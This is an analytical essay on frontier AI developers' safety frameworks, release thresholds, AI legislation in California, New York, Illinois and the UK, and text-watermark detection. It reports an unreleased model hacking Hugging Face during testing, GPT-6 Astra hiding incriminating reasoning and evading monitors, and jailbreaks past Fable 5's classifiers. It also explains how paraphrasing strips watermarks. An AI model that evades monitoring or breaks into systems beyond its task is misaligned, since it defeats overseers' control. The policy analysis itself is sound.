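The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would single out models by the amount of computing used to train them. Many leading developers would instead single them out by what they can do. Under that approach, most models would need no special proof before release, and the developer's burden would grow as a model gained dangerous abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

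If a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, neither jailbreaking it nor stealing its weights will produce that help. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore treats a model that has reached none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk. A developer whose model reaches a threshold may still release it after showing that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI argues in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. Keeping the capability matters most when it also has good uses, as with finding software flaws, which helps people repair them as well as attack them.

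OpenAI releases new models more often than it used to, and supporters also argue that a full review of each would mostly delay harmless ones. The company runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and saves expensive expert studies for doubtful cases. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment only when a new version is materially more capable than the last.

### From a named harm to a release decision

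A developer starts by naming the harms it wants to prevent. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These narrow criteria spare ordinary models but exclude some harms. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the criteria. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion also calls for a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI.

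The developer then sets a threshold by describing what a model would enable someone to do. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

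The next step is to run tests that try hard to draw the ability out, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. Developers don't always try this hard. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in the public log of its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it considered the risk of having seriously underestimated its models low.

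The developer uses the results to decide whether the model has reached the threshold or whether it can't rule this out. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026 with a model called Astra, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and kept testing.

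OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

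When developers are unsure whether a model has reached a threshold, it is cautious to assume that it has, but such doubt becomes more common as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage.

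A developer that finds or suspects a dangerous ability must apply safeguards and test them. OpenAI wanted Astra's safeguards to stop both malicious users and harmful actions the model took without permission. Such unauthorized actions can happen before release. That summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model repository, during a test of its hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back a larger training run until 28 August.

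The last step is to choose a form of release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got it first, with paying users and software developers to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. Those monitors were one of OpenAI's safeguards, so the model had become both more dangerous and harder to monitor.

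Astra is the best public example of the whole procedure, and it shows that a threshold can cause real delay. It is much less clear what result would have stopped the release. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* describes what the safeguards had to achieve but gives no pass mark. A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already criticized the framework for rarely stating how sure OpenAI must be that safeguards work, and said that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

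### Three frameworks compared

The three best-known developers' frameworks roughly follow this procedure. The table covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as of July 2026, Google DeepMind's framework as of April 2026 and OpenAI's as of April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

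| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |
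| Check on the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role | The board can reverse it | Internal reviews, with procedures for escalation |
| What can loosen the requirements | Rivals' conduct, since Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | A rival's release of an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Similar public models with weaker safeguards; for security, the benefits of publishing weights |

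Even where two companies track the same danger, their thresholds differ. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused much of the increase. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. An AI system that tripled the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's test.

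Anthropic has weakened the central promise of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay a model that could automate AI research only if it has a clear lead over its rivals, or if every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic does not yet match them. It remains free to pause in other circumstances.

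In exchange, Anthropic has promised to disclose more. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and must disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models pose a similar one. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to demand an outside review of these reports. But in July Anthropic narrowed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

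OpenAI has also loosened some of its rules and tightened others. Fortune (2025) reported that the company used to rule out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, or even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. This partly reflects a change in what OpenAI measures. It used to retest models with their safeguards on, but now it rates the model's underlying ability and assesses the safeguards separately. The 2025 version of the framework also added safeguards against a model causing harm inside the company, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes as a big improvement.

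Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in April 2026 by adding lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed these thresholds but found the new governance section thin. That section does not name who decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

### When a rival is less careful

All three companies let rivals' behaviour affect what they require of themselves. Anthropic defends this most fully, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

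However, every developer can make the same argument. To try to prevent a race to the bottom, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would slow a decline in standards, but if one developer released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, the others could each lower their safeguards to just above that level.

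Weakened company frameworks could also lead to weaker laws if lawmakers copy them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### One model released in two forms

Releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 kept its hacking ability away from most attackers, but it also prevented other people from using the model for harmless work.

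In June Anthropic tried a more precise design, splitting one underlying model into the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch.

Fable 5 relies heavily on safety classifiers, which Anthropic designed to sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. They should block requests with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and allow routine ones, such as debugging. Tasks that both attackers and security professionals perform fall in between. The classifiers should block the riskier of these, such as developing an exploit, because Anthropic can't yet reliably limit this help to people with a legitimate purpose. They also block many less risky requests as a safety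 margin, so that a jailbreak that gets past them is more likely to reach something harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate ordinary users.

The line between allowed and blocked requests also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but to let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else, it would have been severe then, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Comparing a model with what is already available is sensible for a single flaw that people can patch, but doing so for a whole class of abilities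 would let public models get more dangerous together, with each developer responsible for only a small part of the increase.

Fable 5 shows that a developer can offer most of a model's abilities widely while holding back some. However, Amazon researchers soon found a way past its safeguards. After they reported this, a US order led Anthropic to disable both models in June. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only routine defensive abilities, which less capable models shared.

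None of these decisions followed from a threshold in Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. That policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company lists them among the four gravest risks in its advice to lawmakers. Anthropic may have been stricter than a written threshold would have required, but outsiders can't check these decisions against a published rule.

### A threshold the developer judged uncrossed

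Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical education make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treated the model as having reached this threshold.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of an expert who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time.

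His doubt is about how much warning developers will get. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give warning well before a model reached a threshold, with a sixfold margin for further scaling. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because it could not predict so precisely how far a model was from danger. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model is meant to reach before it becomes dangerous, and tests more often if progress speeds up. Both methods work best when ability grows gradually. After a sudden jump, a good test could still block the finished model's release, but the developer would already have a dangerous model on its computers and might not have safeguards ready.

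### Developers as their own judges

A company that assesses its own model has a financial interest in the result. Under OpenAI's framework, much depends on the company's leaders, who appoint the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice and can decide without it. The board can reverse their decisions, but it may not learn of a mistake in time.

Anthropic concedes much of this criticism. Its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. For now, the policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a risk report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. Reviewers can publish their disagreements. But the regular reports don't come out with every new model, so a model may be released before it is reviewed.

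In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reported that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

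Evaluators inside a company can see evidence that a published report leaves out, and can check whether staff follow the company's procedures. This makes it harder to hide a bad test result. The developer still decides whether to release a model, because none of these evaluators can block a release. METR can only publish what it finds, unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct.

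### Limits that all developers would share

Outside evaluators don't solve the problem of less careful rivals either. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

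A shared limit would weaken the excuse that somebody else will release the model anyway, but only if every serious competitor joined and outsiders could check compliance. It would also need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every word that actually came next a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10.

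Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A developer could then stay within the perplexity limit while its model kept getting better at those tasks, including hacking.

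Perplexity also fits poorly with the developers' own frameworks, which start from a particular harm. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one could design a pathogen. A shared perplexity limit would treat them the same, so developers would still need separate thresholds for dangerous abilities.

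## The case against proof before release

*SB 1047*, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to offer a covered model to the public if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. New York's 2025 bill used nearly the same words. The California bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). It would also have required a safety protocol before training began, a way to shut the model down, and outside audits. Developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. They would have judged the risk themselves and had to take reasonable care, as negligence law already requires of anyone whose work could injure others.

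The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored where people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions and handled no sensitive data or critical decisions. He wanted any rule to rest on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

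Newsom accepted the need to act early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". His point about small models supports using capability to decide which models must meet the release condition, as many developers now do, rather than dropping the condition. His demand for evidence is a more serious objection, but an analysis for the California Assembly gives the counterargument that, if capabilities jump suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to mitigate. The evidence has also grown since 2024, at least for cyberattacks, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed.

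### Harm depends on use

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) developed the point about context further in *AI safety is not a model property*, using the example of phishing. They observe that a phishing email might tell the recipient that a project deadline is near and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all, which would also block marketing and ordinary office work.

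They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped an attacker. They conclude that no test can show that a model is safe from misuse, because the answer to whether someone can misuse it "is always yes". They would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. They would still test models, mainly to give defenders early warning, but they want outsiders to do the testing because a developer has little reason to look hard for a dangerous use that it could not prevent.

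A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model but argues that some work best inside it. The phishing example is convincing because the model supplies one innocent-looking piece and the attacker does everything else. Harm depends less on context when a model can carry out more of the attack by itself. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could cite research finding that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but two years later Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws.

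Nobody can prove a model safe in general, but that is an objection only to a law that requires such proof. The standard in *SB 1047* was unreasonable risk, and a developer making a safety case defends a limited claim about a particular use. Opponents can fairly answer that "unreasonable" is vague, and that a cautious company might hold back a useful model because it could not predict how a court would interpret the term.

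### Small companies and open models

Licensing would probably cost a small company a larger share of its budget than it would cost a large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that supporters of regulating only the uses of AI want developers to be free from "burdensome licensing regimes and thickets of technical standards". In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power.

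Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as *SB 1047* in effect did with its $100 million threshold. But such an exemption could miss a cheap but dangerous model, as Newsom complained. A capability threshold comes closer to sparing small developers while catching every dangerous model, though a small company might have to pay for expert tests just to learn that the rule did not apply to it.

Developers of open-weight models can't control what happens to their models after release. The California Chamber of Commerce raised this objection to *SB 1047* in April 2024, arguing that the bill would require developers to build in a way to fully shut down their models and could make them liable for uses they could not foresee or block (CalChamber, 2024). It thought liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm.

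Amendments later limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, which met part of the objection. The rest is harder to accept, because a developer that can't withdraw a model or supervise its use has its last chance to prevent harm when it decides whether to publish, so there is more reason to ask for evidence then. Making only the malicious user liable does little for the victims of a catastrophe, because few individuals could pay for the damage. The objection is strongest against a rule that makes a developer liable for everything others later do with its model. A rule could instead be based on what a competent tester would have found before publication, including after retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

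### Permission to publish

A government with the power to refuse dangerous models can also use it for political reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), fear that licensing would spread, because keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation would require controlling open weights and then access to hosted models. The government could end up deciding which AI research and products people may share. They ask supporters of licensing to say in advance how much control they would accept. One use of state power that worries them is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

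Lawmakers could limit the danger by making an agency go to court, putting time limits on its orders, or defining its grounds for refusal narrowly, but definitions are often the weak point. Khan, in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises OpenAI's plan for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although the plan's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the phrase. Officials with the legal power to block releases could easily abuse a term that vague.

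Refusing permission in advance also raises a question of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the federal government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released it. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to rely on encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

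Model weights are less clearly speech than source code is, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, and nobody reads billions of numbers that way. A company that runs a model on its own servers is selling a service more than publishing a text. A release condition would therefore probably be easier to defend in court for hosted models than for open weights, even though open weights are the form of release that nobody can undo.

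### One country acting alone

On 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have advanced models independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the idea counter-productive and said no country could pass such a law alone. He feared that Britain would regulate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worried that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In recent trials, a pair of OpenAI systems beat its hardest hacking challenge in only five hours.

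Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away", as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He prefers sector-by-sector oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The government had sounded more open in September, when its AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

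That committee had reached a different view by 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to a model before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about the model's safety. They listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of safety evidence before release and of a power to halt deployment. After Reynolds spoke, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

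How much a country risks by acting alone depends on what developers would lose by leaving it. Britain mostly uses models made by American and Chinese companies. California is in a much stronger position. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies there, and Brice reported that *SB 1047* would have set a de facto national standard. A British ban would do little to stop people from downloading open weights from abroad. The committee concedes that most leading developers are beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global convention on AI safety. Reynolds's argument is a good reason to coordinate a testing requirement with other countries, but it doesn't show that the requirement is a mistake.

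### Resilience instead of restriction

Opponents of release bans still need a way to deal with AI's dangers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They take AI seriously as a transformative technology but expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They would also reform slow institutions, and ask how to make drug testing faster, whereas supporters of safety tests see drug approval as a model to follow.

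Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions can last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. "Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint", they write. If a breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, a society that had relied on restrictions would be unprepared.

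As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan propose, among other measures, that governments pay for AI-assisted security testing of hospitals, schools and power grids, and reward people who report software flaws. Governments could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would hinder a biological attack whether or not AI had helped to plan it. Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems.

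Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* also rejects a strategy of blocking widespread access, though it accepts that misuse could be catastrophic. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how to treat uncertain dangers, arguing that society cannot label some risks speculative and give them low priority, or put off preparing for risks that are not yet immediate.

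Testing before release can support resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, since it needs money and cooperation from many agencies. A hospital with old software, for example, remains vulnerable if nobody has paid for a defence. Until such defences exist, a delay of a few months is more useful than it would be in a well-prepared society, provided somebody uses the time to build them.

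### The rules that became law

Newsom asked experts for advice after vetoing *SB 1047*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended targeted measures that balance AI's benefits against its risks. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's replacement, *SB 53*, which requires disclosure but does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued that July that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, and the heaviest duties in *SB 53* do depend on a company's size.

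California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer's other main duties, according to Mayer Brown's *California enacts SB 53*, are to post a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

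Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly, late changes gave developers with less than $500 million in revenue a lighter reporting duty, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

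Incident reports are meant to supply the evidence that Newsom found missing in 2024, but how much they supply depends on what counts as an incident. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* included some events that only raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. Late changes to *SB 53* limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, so the state may not hear about some near misses. The public will learn even less, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. Defining the term could also take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which ones to report.

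New York's RAISE Act also lost its ban on release before it was finalized. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the top fine for a first violation matches California's maximum.

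Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could find out whether a company follows its published framework, which readers can't check for themselves. But a developer that releases several models a year will release most of them between audits.

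## How detectors work and what theory allows

Knott and colleagues would let each developer choose how to make its output detectable. A flag means something different with each of the four main methods.

| Method | What the developer must do | What a positive result means | What a negative result means | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-only detector | Nothing, though access to the model helps | The item resembles known AI output | The item doesn't resemble it | Models that write more like people; rewording |
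| Watermark | Change how the model picks words, and keep the key | This model probably wrote or reworked part of the text | The text carries too little of this mark; another AI model may have written it | Thorough rewriting; short or predictable text |
| Private log | Store every output and search it | The model once produced something similar | The log holds no close match | Repeated rewording; running the model on a private machine |
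| Signed file metadata | Attach a signed note to each file | The signer vouches that its model made or processed the file | Very little, since anyone can remove the note | Deleting the note; taking a screenshot |

### Detectors that use only the content

Outsiders can build a content-only detector without the developer's help. Some train a classifier on examples of human and machine writing, while others use a statistical test. DetectGPT, for example, makes many small changes to a passage and checks whether a language model assigns the original a higher probability than the altered versions, which tends to happen with machine-written text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, point out that such tests work best with access to the model that produced the text, which outsiders often lack.

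These tools depend on unintended differences between human and AI writing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" more than one might expect, but so do some people. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) warn that classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag work by non-native speakers more often. A developer can estimate the false positive rate only by testing the tool on samples of human writing, and the estimate may not hold for writers not represented in those samples.

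### Counting favoured words

A watermark is a pattern deliberately added to a model's output, so a checker can calculate how often it would appear by chance. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known designs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. The watermarking software uses the previous token to set a random number generator that divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then adds a fixed bonus to the favoured tokens' scores. This makes the model pick favoured tokens more often when several tokens would fit, but when only one fits, the model still picks it.

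A checker who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without the model, and count the favoured words. Treating tokens as words for simplicity, let T be the number of words in the text, g the number of favoured ones, and γ the favoured share of the vocabulary. Someone who wrote without knowing the rule would use about γT favoured words. The test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

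The top line is the surplus of favoured words. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-word text contains 130 favoured words, or 65%. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so z is about 4.2. A human text would score that high about once in 100,000 times. The same 65% share in a 25-word text gives a z of 1.5, and a human text would score that high about once in 15 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a cut-off of 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At a 65% share, a text needs roughly 180 words to reach it.

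A larger bonus makes shorter texts detectable, at some risk to their quality. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, where a quarter of the vocabulary was favoured, a 36-token passage contained 28 favoured tokens, compared with the nine expected by chance. Mixing in human writing lowers the score. If a student adds 200 words of her own to the 200-word text above, about 100 of them will be favoured by chance, and the score for the whole essay falls to 3.

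Light editing removes the mark slowly. In the strictest version of the design, the model uses only favoured words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 words out of 1,000. Each change can spoil two words, because it also alters the list for the next one. Even if 400 words are spoiled, the remaining 600 still give a z of about 6.3. An attacker who has another model reword the whole text changes far more than a fifth of it, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that several rounds of rewording removed most of the signal.

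The calculated false positive rate assumes that each word is an independent chance event. Repeated phrases break this assumption. If the watermark happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", every "Barack Obama" adds to the score, and a human article about him could trigger a false alarm. Counting each pair of words only once fixes this. A regulator could then largely work out the false positive rate in advance, which is an advantage over a trained classifier.

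### Changing the source of randomness

The bonus makes favoured words more likely than the model's own probabilities would, which can lower the quality of the writing. SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Dathathri and colleagues describe, avoids this by changing only the source of the random numbers used to choose between words. Developers can add it without retraining a model. Google uses it for its Gemini models, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version for Claude to comply with EU law.

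SynthID-Text computes a random seed from a secret key and the last few tokens (four in the experiments). The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws candidate tokens according to the model's ordinary probabilities and runs a tournament among them. It pairs the candidates, keeps the higher-scoring token in each pair, and breaks ties at random. It repeats this with the winners, using new scores each round, until one token remains. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running a tournament of that length would take about a billion draws, but a formula can replace them.

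Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance of coming next. In a single round, half of all pairs contain the same word twice, so the scores make no difference. In the other half, the word with the higher score wins. The chance of "grey" therefore rises to 75% if the key gives it the higher score and falls to 25% if "overcast" scores higher. Averaged over many seeds, "grey" still comes up half the time. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that this average matches the model's original probabilities, whatever they are and however many rounds are run, as long as words are compared in pairs. Comparing larger groups gives a stronger signal but distorts the model's choices.

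To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores and looks for more 1s than chance would produce. The original scheme also includes a detector trained to weigh this evidence. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a different watermark, instead tests SynthID-Text with a z-score like the one above, because a false positive "can constitute a wrongful accusation". A trained detector may catch more AI text, but a rule requiring a very low false positive rate would be easier to enforce with a z-score, because its distribution under chance is known.

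The tournament also explains why some text carries little signal. If one word has a 99% chance of coming next, only about 2% of pairs contain two different words, so the key can rarely affect the choice. Facts and code are often this predictable. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one right answer, and says that comments within code leave more room for the watermark. A proofread essay carries the watermark only in Claude's few corrections, whereas a translation carries it throughout because Claude chooses every word. Dathathri and colleagues add that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models. Watermarks may therefore weaken as models improve, even if people can't tell the difference in quality.

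Short texts have the same problem because they contain few word choices. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives the example of a few sentences about the weather with seven choices between two equally good words, which makes 128 possible versions. Even if the key determined all seven choices, a person would match them by chance once in 128 times.

A strong score also doesn't show how the model contributed. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, though a teacher might treat those two cases very differently.

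### Logs and signed files

Comparing a suspect text with a log of the model's outputs can identify text that carries almost no watermark, such as code. Searching the log for similar meaning instead of identical wording also catches more paraphrases. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this method and found that it detected text reworded once much more reliably than text reworded five times.

A detector that searches a developer's logs for reworded matches can easily be used against an innocent person. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a malicious teacher who asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay. The log then contains a close match for the essay, and the detector flags the student's original. A date on each log entry would help only if the student could prove that the essay came first. The developer must also keep users' conversations, which creates a privacy risk even if nobody outside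 the company can read them.

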